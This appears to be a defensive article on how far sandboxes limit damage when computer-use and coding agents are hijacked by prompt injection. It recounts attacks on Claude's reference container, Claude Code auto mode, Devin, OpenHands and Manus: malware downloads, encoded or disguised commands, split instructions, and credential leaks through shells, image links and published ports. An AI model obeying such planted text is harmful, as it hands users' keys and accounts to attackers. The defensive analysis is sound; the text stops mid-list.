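# What a sandbox contains when a computer-use agent is hijacked

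## What a hijacked agent is, and what a sandbox is meant to contain

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. It often has a command line too. People use these agents to fill in forms, test websites, copy records between programs and do research online. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer such models. All three warn developers that text on a web page or in a document can redirect the agent, and advise running it in a sandbox, which is any environment meant to limit what the programs inside it can reach.

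Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published on 25 May 2026, splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because people keep giving agents more access. A sandbox is meant to limit that damage, which engineers call the blast radius. After a hijacking, the blast radius includes everything an attacker can read, change or use until someone cuts off the access.

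### The agent loop

The model usually runs on its vendor's servers, away from the computer it operates. A program written by the developer carries messages between the two. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's developer documentation, sets out the cycle:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, for example to save a picture of a cat to the desktop.
2. The model replies with one or more actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a pair of coordinates or typing a word.
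3. The program performs those actions on the machine and returns the results, usually with a new screenshot.
4. The model examines the results and either asks for further actions or reports that it has finished.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat without any input from the user. OpenAI's and Google's versions work in nearly the same way. A single turn can now include several actions. Claude can return a batch of actions that may complete a whole multistep operation, so Anthropic tells developers who want human approval to ask for it before each action. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that operate the interface, so one reply can contain loops and many clicks.

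### How text takes control

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is possible because the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model through the same channel. According to *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the model has no structural mechanism for separating instructions from data.

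Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one of the pages contains a passage addressed to AI agents, perhaps in type too pale for a person to notice. The model receives that passage in the next screenshot. If it treats the passage as part of its task, its next action serves the attacker, who hasn't had to break into anything. The loop continues as before, with the same mouse, keyboard and logged-in accounts. A hijacking can go further if the agent downloads and runs a program that gives the attacker direct control of the machine, as happened in a 2024 demonstration against Anthropic's reference container. The attacker then no longer needs the model. The term "hijacked agent" covers both situations.

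*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey that traces the attack to work by Greshake and colleagues in 2023, lists other routes besides web pages: emails, PDFs, database records, images, audio, messages from other agents and the descriptions of the tools an agent uses. An attack can also come through the user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the defences trained into the model had nothing unusual to detect.

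Planted instructions succeed at rates that vary widely between models and tests. According to figures VentureBeat took from the safety document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a single attempt against an agent working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 57.1% of cases even with safeguards on. For the later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's results are more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks typed straight into the chat and higher ones for attacks arriving through tools and outside content.

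Such percentages can be unreliable. When *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* re-scored the same recordings of agent behaviour, a careless scoring rule gave an attack success rate of 21.7%, where the correct figure was 1.2%. Another defect in the same benchmark removed 91% of the attack texts before the agent saw them, yet still counted each as an attack. Errors like these can make a model look more or less secure than it is. The improvement in recent models looks real where the same test shows it, as the Gray Swan figures do. But an attacker can plant text in many places and try again, so a small success rate per attempt adds up. Anthropic reported a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones, and concluded that defences in the model are not enough on their own.

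### Four kinds of isolation

The kinds of sandbox differ mainly in where the boundary around the agent's programs lies. The kernel, the core of an operating system, matters a lot here because it controls every program's use of files, memory and the network.

An **operating-system sandbox** separates an agent from parts of the computer it runs on, using rules that the kernel enforces on particular programs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets the agent read files, but lets it write only inside its project folder and blocks network access. Read access is risky because ordinary files often contain passwords and keys. For that reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's red team, recommends blocking reads outside the project folder.

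A **container** gives a group of processes its own file system and hides the other files and processes on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox. Like an operating-system sandbox, it still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can give a hijacked agent access to the whole computer. Some providers add gVisor, a layer that handles most kernel requests in place of the host's kernel. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to sharing the kernel directly but considers it potentially weaker than full virtualisation.

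A **virtual machine** (VM), also called the guest, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor separates it from the host. An attacker who gains complete control of the guest's operating system still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. A **microVM** is a stripped-down VM that starts quickly. Operators usually discard it after one session.

A **cloud desktop** runs in a provider's data centre, normally inside a VM or a container, and sends the user a picture of its screen. The agent is physically separate from the user's own computer, so the provider's job is instead to protect its own infrastructure and to protect its customers from one another. Anthropic says the containers in which its chat service runs code serve this purpose, because no code runs on the user's machine.

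All four set boundaries between programs and computers. A webmail account is on the mail company's servers, outside all of these boundaries, and the agent reaches it over a connection that the sandbox must allow for the agent to do its work. Isolation can also hinder defenders. When companies asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside the VM of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, Anthropic answered that the isolation containing the agent also kept the monitoring out.

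### What the vendors advise

In late 2026 the three companies recommended much the same four precautions to developers. The table quotes Anthropic's documentation of 23 October 2026, OpenAI's guide of 27 November, and Google's *Computer use* page of 29 October. Google's entry on sensitive data comes from the September version of that page.

| Precaution | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
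| Separate machine | "a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges" | "an isolated browser or VM" | A VM, a container or "a dedicated browser profile with limited permissions" |
| Sensitive data | "Avoiding giving the model access to sensitive data" | "keep credentials out of page text and screenshots" | Avoid tasks involving "critical decisions, sensitive data" |
| Internet access | "an allowlist of domains" | "an allow list of sites and actions" | A blocklist, or better, "a more restrictive allowlist" |
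| Human confirmation | For decisions with "meaningful real-world consequences" | For "purchases, data transmission, destructive changes" and similar | Whenever the safety system returns a request for confirmation |

An allowlist is the list of addresses a sandbox may contact. The companies differ in how strictly they define a separate machine. A browser profile separates one set of cookies and saved passwords from another, but the browser still runs on whatever computer the user installed it on.

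Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)* already gave the same four precautions, in nearly the same words, in February 2025, when the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company has since added classifiers that scan screenshots for planted instructions, but it tells developers that the precautions "remain important even with these classifiers in place".

The set-up recipes that OpenAI had online on 5 December 2026 are more concrete. OpenAI tells developers using its container recipe not to mount personal files, credentials or the Docker socket. Mounting a folder makes it visible inside the sandbox, and the Docker socket lets a program control the host's container software. The recipe's container has no outside network connection. For tasks that need the internet, OpenAI recommends a VM or an environment that allows outgoing traffic only to the sites the task requires. The container's files disappear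 when it stops, but screenshots that the developer saved on the host remain.

NVIDIA's guidance is for coding agents, which it counts as computer-use agents because they run commands with the user's own permissions. It requires restrictions on outgoing traffic, on writing outside the project folder and on changing configuration files, but only recommends a separate kernel. This suggests that the team behind the guidance, whose job is to attack such systems, worries more about what can leave through permitted routes than about an attacker breaking out of the sandbox.

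Human confirmation is probably the weakest of the four precautions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. The second precaution is to keep sensitive data away from the agent, but most people want an agent to work on their own mail, files and accounts. Many users of OpenClaw and similar desktop agents also didn't run them on a separate machine.

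### Five questions about the blast radius

Knowing that an agent ran in a VM is therefore not enough to say what a hijacking cost. Five questions get closer.

1. **What data was inside?** This includes leftovers. Long-running sandboxes, NVIDIA warns, collect cached credentials, old project files and private code that the present task has no use for.
2. **What did its credentials open?** A key a few dozen characters long may open a company's entire cloud storage. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there. Hence NVIDIA's suggestion of a credential broker, a component outside the agent's reach that supplies short-lived access on demand.
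3. **Where could it send traffic?** Outgoing traffic, or egress, carries stolen data out and lets an attacker steer the machine from a distance.
4. **What did the host or a later session read back?** Files that leave the sandbox may run with full permissions elsewhere. Instructions left in an agent's memory or in a shared folder can hijack the next session when the agent loads them, a danger that Anthropic expects to grow.
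5. **How long did access last?** Destroying the sandbox stops the programs in it. It does not cancel a password or token that the attacker has already copied.

In an invented example, a small firm has an agent that files invoices. The agent runs in a VM on the bookkeeper's computer, with a browser that stays logged in to the firm's accounts mailbox. Each morning it opens the new messages and saves the attached invoices, under tidy names, in a folder that the VM shares with the bookkeeper's computer. One day an invoice arrives with planted instructions in it, and the agent follows them.

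The data inside the VM is whatever the browser has stored and the invoices in the folder, which include suppliers' names, prices and bank details. The VM keeps the rest of the bookkeeper's disk out of reach, as the firm intended.

The credentials in the VM give the attacker access to far more than the data stored there. With the mailbox login, the attacker can read every message in the account, including those unrelated to invoices, and write to customers in the firm's name. The attacker may also be able to get into accounts whose passwords were never in the VM, because many online services email password-reset links to the registered address.

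If the VM has unrestricted internet access, a hijacked agent can send the invoices anywhere. Even if the firm allows connections only to its mail provider, which the task needs, the agent can still email the invoices to the attacker.

The bookkeeper reads files from the shared folder, so if the agent has changed the account number on a genuine invoice, the bookkeeper may pay the attacker from an uncompromised computer. The agent's session the next morning opens the same folder and will read any instructions left there, even if the firm rebuilds the VM every night.

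The attacker's access and changes can outlast the VM. The browser holds a session cookie, a token that lets it act as the user without asking for the password again. A copied cookie may keep working until the mail provider ends that session. A rule that forwards incoming mail to the attacker can survive a password change. The altered invoice stays in the folder, and the change may go unnoticed until somebody compares it with the original.

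The firm could easily have prevented some of this without strengthening the VM. A login that could only read a single mail folder would have stopped the impersonation and most of the password resets. Letting the agent add files to the shared folder but not change existing ones would have protected the older invoices.

### Two claims in one word

"Sandboxed" can mean that the host is protected, or that the user's data and accounts are protected. In the invoice agent's case, only the host was protected. Vendors' descriptions can conflate the two. Orgo, which rents out cloud desktops for agents, tells customers that "anything the agent does stays on that one computer" and that deleting the computer ends it. That is a fair description of files and running programs, but not of an email the agent has sent or a payment it has made. Steel, which rents out browsers for agents, is more careful. It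 warns in its guide that isolating a session does not settle whether an instruction found in a page should override the developer's own policy.

A sandbox can also fail to protect the host. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6-Cyber the task of escaping from an ordinary VM on a Linux computer, which it did three times. This differs greatly from a hijacking by a sentence planted on a web page, because the model was built for security work and worked for hours on its operator's orders. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) adds that Firecracker, a widely used microVM, offered some containment in the tests, though vulnerabilities remained.

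## Anthropic's reference container: a web page gets malware run inside it

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024, but it did not supply a computer for the model to operate. To get developers started, it published a reference container that starts with one command and runs a Linux desktop with Firefox, a C compiler and the program that carries messages to and from Claude. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, the software developer Willison (2024) describes running the container on a Mac that day and asking Claude to search a website for pelicans, which worked first time. By 25 October Willison was writing about an attack on the container by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in AI agents.

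Rehberger described the test in *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He wrote a web page that linked to a program designed to connect to his server and run commands sent from it. He first tried to get Claude to download the program through the command line, but Claude objected to the untrusted address. He then reduced the page to one sentence, in which he asked the computer to download a "Support Tool" and launch it. Claude clicked the link in Firefox, searched the disk when the file wasn't where it expected, made the file executable and ran it. This gave Rehberger a remote shell, a command line through which he could control the machine from elsewhere.

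### What the shell could reach

Rehberger used the shell to find his program in the downloads folder and went no further. He did not report a success rate. His test showed that an attacker could get in, and Anthropic's set-up instructions show what the attacker could then reach. *Anthropic Computer Use Demo* contains a copy of those instructions, which was online in February 2025 with a modified version of the project by the GitHub user abhinavpola. The main launch command in that copy is the one Willison ran on launch day.

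Claude worked in the container under an ordinary account named "computeruse", but that account could evidently act as administrator. Willison had Claude install software with Ubuntu's package manager, and a deletion test by the security firm HiddenLayer, described below, removed system files. Both normally require administrator rights. Programs that Claude launches run under the same account, so Rehberger could probably have taken over the whole container, read every file in it and watched the screen.

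Those rights gave an attacker little power over the host. The launch command left Docker's usual restrictions in place and did not give the container access to the Docker socket. To escape, an attacker would have needed a flaw in Docker or in the kernel that the container shares. On a Mac, that kernel belongs to a Linux VM that Docker runs, which adds another boundary. Rehberger did not attempt an escape. The user's documents, the host's programs and the passwords saved in the host's own browser stayed out of his reach.

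**Data.** The container held very little of the user's data when it started. During use, it accumulated task documents and downloads. It also received whatever the user typed into the chat window, because the program behind that window ran in the container. If anyone logged in to a website in the container's Firefox, the session cookie was stored there too.

The program that calls Claude has to present an API key, the secret that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic put this program inside the container, so the key had to be there too. In its instructions, Anthropic described this arrangement as "weakly separated". The launch command passed the key in as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts. (Devin, a coding agent with its own cloud machine, had a similar weakness.) The container also saved the key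 in its settings folder. Someone with a shell in the container could have read it in either place.

Developers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud had more to lose, because the container then needed credentials for that cloud.

| Route to Claude | What entered the container | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic directly | An API key | Use Claude at the owner's expense |
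| Amazon Bedrock, suggested option | The host's folder of AWS settings and credentials | Whatever any of the credentials in the folder permit |
| Amazon Bedrock, alternative | One AWS access key, with its secret and session token | Whatever that identity permits, usually until the token expires |
| Google Vertex | The file that stores the developer's Google Cloud login | Whatever the developer may do in Google Cloud through that login |

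The suggested Amazon option is the worst of these because a developer's AWS folder may hold keys for several accounts, with permissions unrelated to Claude. Launching the container as instructed conflicts with Anthropic's advice to keep sensitive data away from the model. A developer could limit the loss by creating a separate key for the container. In 2025, after an attack on a Google coding agent, Willison recommended tying any credential an agent can see to a non-production account with a strict spending limit.

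The launch command did not restrict **outgoing traffic**. Anthropic recommended an allowlist but left developers to build one. An allowlist that left out Rehberger's site would have stopped the attack at the first step, because Claude could not have opened the page. Without one, Rehberger could also have used the connection that gave him the shell to copy out files and keys or to attack other people's machines. Docker's default network also normally lets a container contact other computers on the host's local network, so an office file server may have been within reach.

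The launch command also published four ports, numbered openings through which outside programs can connect to the container. Modal, which rents out cloud sandboxes, explains in its instructions for running Anthropic's container that one port serves the chat interface and another serves a view of the desktop in a browser. A third combines the two, and the fourth has the usual number for remote-desktop connections. All four lead into the container, so they gave Rehberger no route to the host. But by default, Docker opens published ports on all of the host's network addresses. Without a firewall, somebody on the same café or office network might have been able to connect directly to the agent's desktop, without prompt injection.

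In the standard set-up, the container could read and write only one folder on the host's disk, the settings folder, which Anthropic mounted so that settings would survive between runs. This folder holds the API key and the custom system prompt, which contains the user's standing instructions to Claude. An attacker who added a line to that prompt could have hijacked the next session, even in a new container, without another malicious page. Rehberger did not test this, but it follows from the folder's purpose. Anthropic's launch command for developers of the demo also mounted the demo's source code, so a hijacked agent could have altered the code on the developer's disk.

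Stopping the container would have ended Rehberger's session. Each launch creates a fresh container from the original image, so his program would not have been in the next one. But the launch command does not delete the old container, so its downloads and cookies stay on the host's disk until somebody removes them. A stolen API key keeps working until its owner notices the theft and revokes the key.

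### A deletion that stayed inside

HiddenLayer published *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) on 24 October 2024. In the test, Martin placed a PDF of set-up instructions in the container's home folder and asked Claude to open it and follow the instructions. The PDF contained a command to delete every file on the system. Claude recognised the command as dangerous and stopped.

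Martin then encoded the command in the document so that Claude could not see at a glance what it did. He also added a note saying that the machine was a virtual environment for security testing where dangerous commands were acceptable. Claude decoded the command and ran it, which deleted the container's entire file system.

The note was close to the truth, since Claude was in a container and a security company was testing it. But a real attacker could make the same claim to any agent in a sandbox, and the model can't easily check what else the sandbox is connected to. Martin tried only a couple of documents, so the test doesn't measure how often the trick would work. It does show that Claude's refusal of the plain command was poor evidence of how it would respond to a disguised one.

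The user could launch another container within minutes, whereas on an ordinary computer they would have had to reinstall the operating system and restore any backups. A disposable machine protects against deletion better than against other kinds of harm, because the image can replace everything the attacker destroyed except the work done in that session.

Even so, the standard launch command left some of the host's files exposed. When an administrator deletes files inside a container, the deletion normally extends to any writable folder that the host has shared with it. Martin does not report what happened to the settings folder. In the suggested Amazon set-up, the same deletion could have erased the developer's AWS credentials from the host's disk. Mounting the credentials folder as read-only would have prevented their deletion but not their theft.

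### What Anthropic has changed since

The container is still Anthropic's worked example. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation links to it and describes the desktop, the tools and the agent loop as all running inside one Docker container "for security and isolation". The program that needs the API key is therefore still on the machine that Claude controls. Anthropic also released another demo in May 2026, which it announced in *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* as a way to show newer methods.

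Most of the documented change is on the model's side. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags an instruction in a screenshot or other tool result, it now prompts Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn this off, for instance when no human is present to answer. Rehberger's one-sentence page is the sort of text these classifiers are meant to detect, and the attack would probably fail against a current model.

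Modal's version runs the container on Modal's servers, which puts the user's own computer out of the attacker's reach, but Modal still supplies the API key to the sandbox while it runs. The more direct way to protect the key is to move the agent loop out of the sandbox. In 2026 Willison worked with the research lab Prime Radiant on what he calls external sandboxes, in which the agent stays outside and only the code it executes runs inside. An attacker with a shell in such a sandbox would not find the model's key there, but could still reach the task's files and use any internet access the developer had allowed.

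### Auto mode in August 2026

Rehberger's later result concerns Claude Code, which many people run directly on their own computers. Its auto mode replaces requests for human approval with a classifier that checks whether an action is safe. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic staff had told him that almost everyone at the company used it. The change is understandable, since users had been approving nearly every request.

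Most actions never reach the classifier because Claude Code first checks them against a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and against any permissions the user has set. Anthropic says auto mode drops user permissions known to allow arbitrary code to run, but calls this filtering best-effort.

Anthropic had hired Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), tested in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* whether an attack designed to defeat it would also fail.

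Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a website made to look like an archive of notebook records. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Claude downloaded the records but refused to run the decoding program that came with them. It wrote its own decoder instead, as Rehberger had expected, and the decoder loaded one of his files by mistake. That file connected the computer to his server. In another version, the file started a second Claude session with its own access to tools.

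Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts behind Rehberger's reported success rate of 60–80%. The main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two forms of the other attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Five runs are too few to tell 60% from 80%, but ten successes in fifteen are enough to show that the earlier zero, measured on those 72 scenarios, doesn't tell us what a determined attacker could achieve.

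In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, pointed out that the classifier had allowed the program to start and then prevented its removal. He later accepted a reader's objection that this was not classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the website and instead made a series of reasonable choices in a folder the attacker had arranged. A filter that searches for planted instructions may therefore find none, while a limit on where the computer can send traffic works the same way whether or not the attack uses them.

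Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, which The Next Web quotes, the company called auto mode a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee". Rehberger concluded that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control of outgoing traffic. Crosley reads Anthropic's reply as supporting that conclusion.

The two tests also show how the 2024 container limited the attack. In 2024, Rehberger reached only the container's home folder. His 2026 attack ran on a Mac, where the second Claude session wrote files into the user's home folder. His advice now, as Willison quotes it, is to run unattended agents in a container, a VM or an operating-system sandbox, restrict egress, monitor the agents, and keep home directories, SSH keys and cloud credentials away from them.

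## Devin's cloud machine: secrets stored where the agent can read them

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, runs on a machine in Cognition's cloud, so it can't reach the user's home folder. The machine has a command line and a browser, and users send Devin tasks through a web chat or Slack. In April 2025 Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access and tested what an attacker could get out of the machine. He published the results in August, when he was releasing a report on an AI tool every day (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*).

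Rehberger easily took over Devin's machine. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, he describes asking Devin to look into a GitHub issue (a fault report on a software project) that mentioned a support tool. Devin went from there to his website, downloaded a program, hit a permissions error, fixed the error itself and launched the program. This gave Rehberger a remote shell, much as his attack on Anthropic's container had six months earlier.

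In early attempts Devin cancelled the program fairly quickly, so Rehberger set his server to send its commands the moment the connection opened. He estimated that secrets could then leave the machine within a few milliseconds, too fast for anyone watching the session to react.

### How the secrets reached the agent

A coding agent needs credentials to fetch private code, install private packages and test programs against real services, and Cognition gave users a place to store them. According to Cognition's 2025 instructions, *Session-Specific Secrets*, an application could read a stored secret "like a normal ENV variable". Cognition encrypted the secrets in storage, which protects them from someone who steals a disk but not from a program on the machine where they arrive decrypted. Anthropic's container also received its API key as an environment variable and had the same weakness.

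Secrets in the organisation-wide store were available in every later session anyone in the organisation started, so a session that only had to summarise a web page had the same keys as one that deployed software. Cognition suggested putting secrets that belonged to one repository (a project's code and its history) on Devin's machine, either as environment variables or in a .env file, a plain text file of settings. The user then took a snapshot of the machine, and every session started from that snapshot had a copy of the secrets.

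### Ways out of the machine

Devin had unrestricted internet access by default. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes several channels through which the secrets could leak.

The simplest way to extract the secrets was through the shell. Rehberger planted his instructions in a GitHub issue about a runtime error and asked Devin to investigate. Devin made several mistakes while trying to send its environment variables to his server, but corrected each one and succeeded. Devin could also leak secrets through its browser by visiting an address with the secrets appended to it. In another run, it pasted Jira and Slack tokens into a form on an outside website.

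A hijacked Devin could also leak a secret by putting it in the address of an image in a chat reply. The chat window then requested the image from the attacker's server, which sent the secret along with the request. A chat window normally runs in the user's own browser, so the request didn't come from Devin's machine, and an allowlist on that machine would not have stopped it.

Rehberger also tried to leak data through Slack, which can fetch a preview of any link in a message and thereby send out whatever data the link contains. The attempt failed, apparently because Cognition had turned previews off for Devin's posts. A user who clicked the link would still have sent the hidden data.

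Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes a route into the machine. Devin has a tool that gives a local port a public web address so users can try websites it has built. Rehberger got Devin to serve its files on a port and publish that port, then used the image flaw to get the address. Devin refused at first but complied when he split the instructions across two web pages. No person had to approve the publication. Because the connection ran through Cognition's own service, an ordinary restriction on outgoing traffic might not have blocked it.

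Two other agents had similar weaknesses:

- **OpenHands**, formerly OpenDevin, leaked its GitHub token through a chat image. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, the model refused the direct request but complied when Rehberger described the token less openly. OpenHands also hid the token whenever it appeared in output, but its filter did not recognise an encoded copy.
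- **Manus**, a general-purpose agent, had a code editor on its machine that could be used through a browser. In Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, a PDF made Manus publish the editor to the internet, read the editor's password from a settings file and send both the address and the password to Rehberger. He could then log in and control the machine.

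### Cognition's response

Cognition had invited vulnerability reports on a page dated January 2025, and it acknowledged Rehberger's report within days of receiving it on 6 April. It then left his questions about fixes unanswered for more than 120 days, so he published. (OpenHands' developers took 148 days and replied on the day his post appeared.)

Devin now handles secrets differently, though it is unclear whether his report prompted the change. According to Cognition's current instructions, *Secrets & Site Cookies*, Devin gives each secret only to the commands and tools that need it and no longer exports secrets into every shell. Malware that Devin launches may therefore find no secrets in its environment. The change is a weaker defence when Devin itself follows an attacker's instructions, because Devin decides which commands need a secret. Owners can reduce this risk by requiring approval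 before each use of a secret, but the setting is off by default.

According to Cognition's *Security Profiles*, administrators can also create profiles that restrict the machine to an allowlist, make repository access read-only or remove the token for GitHub's command-line program. Sessions without a profile run without these restrictions. On 11 November 2026, nineteen months after Rehberger's report, Cognition added a profile option that stops images from other sites from loading until the user clicks them. Cognition's release notes for Devin, *2026* (2026), list this change.

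### Why the laptop was safe and the accounts were not

None of these attacks gave Rehberger access to the files on a user's computer, so in that respect the cloud machine worked as a buyer would expect. The image channel involved the user's browser, but only to fetch a picture.

The user's accounts had no such protection. A GitHub token is a string of characters that GitHub normally accepts from any computer, so a thief doesn't need to stay on Devin's machine or get from there to the laptop. A thief can do whatever the stolen secret's permissions allow, and moving the secret from a laptop to a cloud machine doesn't change those permissions. The move can even make matters worse if the agent on the cloud machine reads web pages all day.

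Rehberger advised against joining Devin's machine to a company network, because an attacker with a shell on the machine could then try to break into internal systems that are closed to the internet.

The secrets that people leave on agent machines differ in what they open:

| What is left | How it usually gets there | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | Environment variables and settings files | Use a service at the owner's expense and read any data the key covers |
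| Repository tokens | Git settings or GitHub's command-line program | Copy private code and, with write access, change it |
| SSH keys | Files that let the agent log in to servers or push code | Enter every server that trusts the key, often with no expiry date |
| .env files | Project folders and machine snapshots | Use everything in the file, often a database password and several API keys |
| Saved passwords | The browser or the agent's secret store | Log in as the user and perhaps change the account's settings |
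| Keys in screenshots or logs | Command output, error messages and web pages that display a key | Use the key, without ever having touched the machine |

A second login factor provides less protection if the agent can read that too. Cognition's secrets store accepts the seeds from which authenticator apps compute one-time codes, and anyone who copies the password and the seed can produce valid codes indefinitely. Cognition advises users to store seeds only for accounts they have set up for Devin. Session cookies and the temporary credentials of cloud machines are also useful to an attacker.

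Vendors try to keep keys out of logs by masking them. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent receives its secrets as environment variables, and GitHub masks their values in the session logs, according to its *Configure secrets and variables*. Masking helps against accidental leaks, but it fails when a key appears in a form the filter doesn't expect, as the OpenHands test showed, and a text filter can't hide a key visible in a screenshot. In October 2026 Cognition began hiding each line of a private key separately, because earlier filtering could miss a key if a command printed only part of it.

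An attacker may not need a server to receive the key. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a 2026 test by the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Guan typed an instruction into the title of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and Anthropic's security-review agent posted its own API key as a comment on GitHub. An allowlist containing only GitHub would have permitted that comment. The same trick worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

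### The same theft with two different tokens

Suppose a firm has 40 private repositories and asks an agent to fix a bug in one of them. The agent starts work at 10:00 with a GitHub token. At 10:20 it reads a planted instruction and sends the token to an attacker. The firm finds out three days later.

A developer might have given the agent a token that covers all 40 repositories and never expires. Such access is common because it saves trouble later. Cognition recommends granting Devin access to all repositories in one of its GitHub set-up guides. With this token, the attacker has 72 hours to copy all the firm's repositories and search old versions for passwords that were deleted but never cancelled. If the token also permits changes, the attacker can add code to any project that doesn't require a review.

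If the agent had instead held a token for only the repository with the bug, valid until 11:00, the attacker would have had 40 minutes of access to that one repository. GitHub issues one-hour tokens to registered apps, and an app can request a token limited to selected repositories.

The token's narrow scope provides most of the protection against copying. Software can copy a repository in seconds or minutes, so the attacker still gets that one project's code. With a one-hour token for all 40 repositories, the attacker might have copied most of them before 11:00. The short life matters more against attacks that take time, such as reading each day's new code, waiting for a quiet weekend to plant a change, or selling the access.

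Neither restriction reverses what the attacker has already done. A malicious change made at 10:25 stays in the project until someone removes it, and a database password in the copied code works until someone changes it. The expiry also doesn't help if the agent's machine can request a new token when the old one expires, because an attacker who still controls the machine can do the same.

The narrow token is somewhat less convenient for the firm. Someone has to choose the repository, and if the bug is in a shared library, the agent has to stop and ask.

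### Removing secrets before the agent starts

The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs each task in two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the set-up phase has access to the secrets and the network, and installs what the project requires. Codex removes the secrets before the agent phase begins. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

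OpenAI's *Cloud environments* distinguishes secrets from ordinary environment variables, which remain available throughout the task. A user who enters a key as an ordinary variable therefore leaves it within the agent's reach. A set-up script can also expose a login by saving it to a package manager's settings file, which may remain after the original secret is removed.

Some work also needs a credential partway through. In *Codex scheme for operations requiring secret access after "setup" runs*, a user on OpenAI's forum called the arrangement "an almost immediate blocker to serious use" for projects with private packages. The user proposed something close to a credential broker, an installation script that the agent could start but that would run in a separate sandbox with the secret.

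### Tokens for one project or one session

In *Coding Agents in KVM*, Nagashima (2026) presents a reference design for researchers who want to run agents on their own hardware. KVM is the virtualisation system built into Linux. Each project gets its own Ubuntu VM, in which the agent has full administrator rights. The VM shares no folders with the host, and Nagashima assumes that an attacker may take over the VM completely.

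The design lets the agent use an account without giving it control of the account. Passwords, passkeys, recovery codes and the browser sessions used to administer the accounts stay on the host or another trusted computer. When the agent needs a service, the user approves the login there, and the VM receives a token. Nagashima recommends a GitHub token that covers only the project's repositories and has an expiry date. For paid AI services, he recommends a spending cap that cannot be raised with the token, and notes that a budget alert does not stop spending.

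Nagashima acknowledges that an attacker with administrator rights in the VM can steal the tokens and use them for whatever they permit. The attacker can also switch off the firewall inside the VM, which blocks private network addresses by default. After a suspected hijacking, the user has to revoke the tokens from the trusted computer. Nagashima's group has used the design in four projects but has not yet tested its host and network controls against a fully compromised VM.

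Anthropic's Claude Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and gives the VM a token with reduced permissions that lasts one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's own, so it can cut off a hijacked session without logging the user out elsewhere. Cognition has made a similar change in one integration. Since November 2026, new connections to Gerrit, a code-review system, have exchanged a long-lived password for short-lived tokens.

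### One request through a credential broker

A short-lived token is still a secret on the agent's machine, which a credential broker avoids. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source example that runs each job in a microVM and keeps the keys on the host. In a demonstration, a program in the microVM asked GitHub which account it was logged in to. The request travels as follows:

1. Before the job starts, the operator gives Tracekit Box the GitHub token. The operator ties it to GitHub's API server and to one header, the line in a web request that normally carries the login. The microVM receives a placeholder, a label followed by 32 meaningless characters.
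2. The program in the microVM writes its request in the usual way, with the placeholder where the token should be.
3. The microVM has no network card. The request can leave only through a channel to a proxy on the host.
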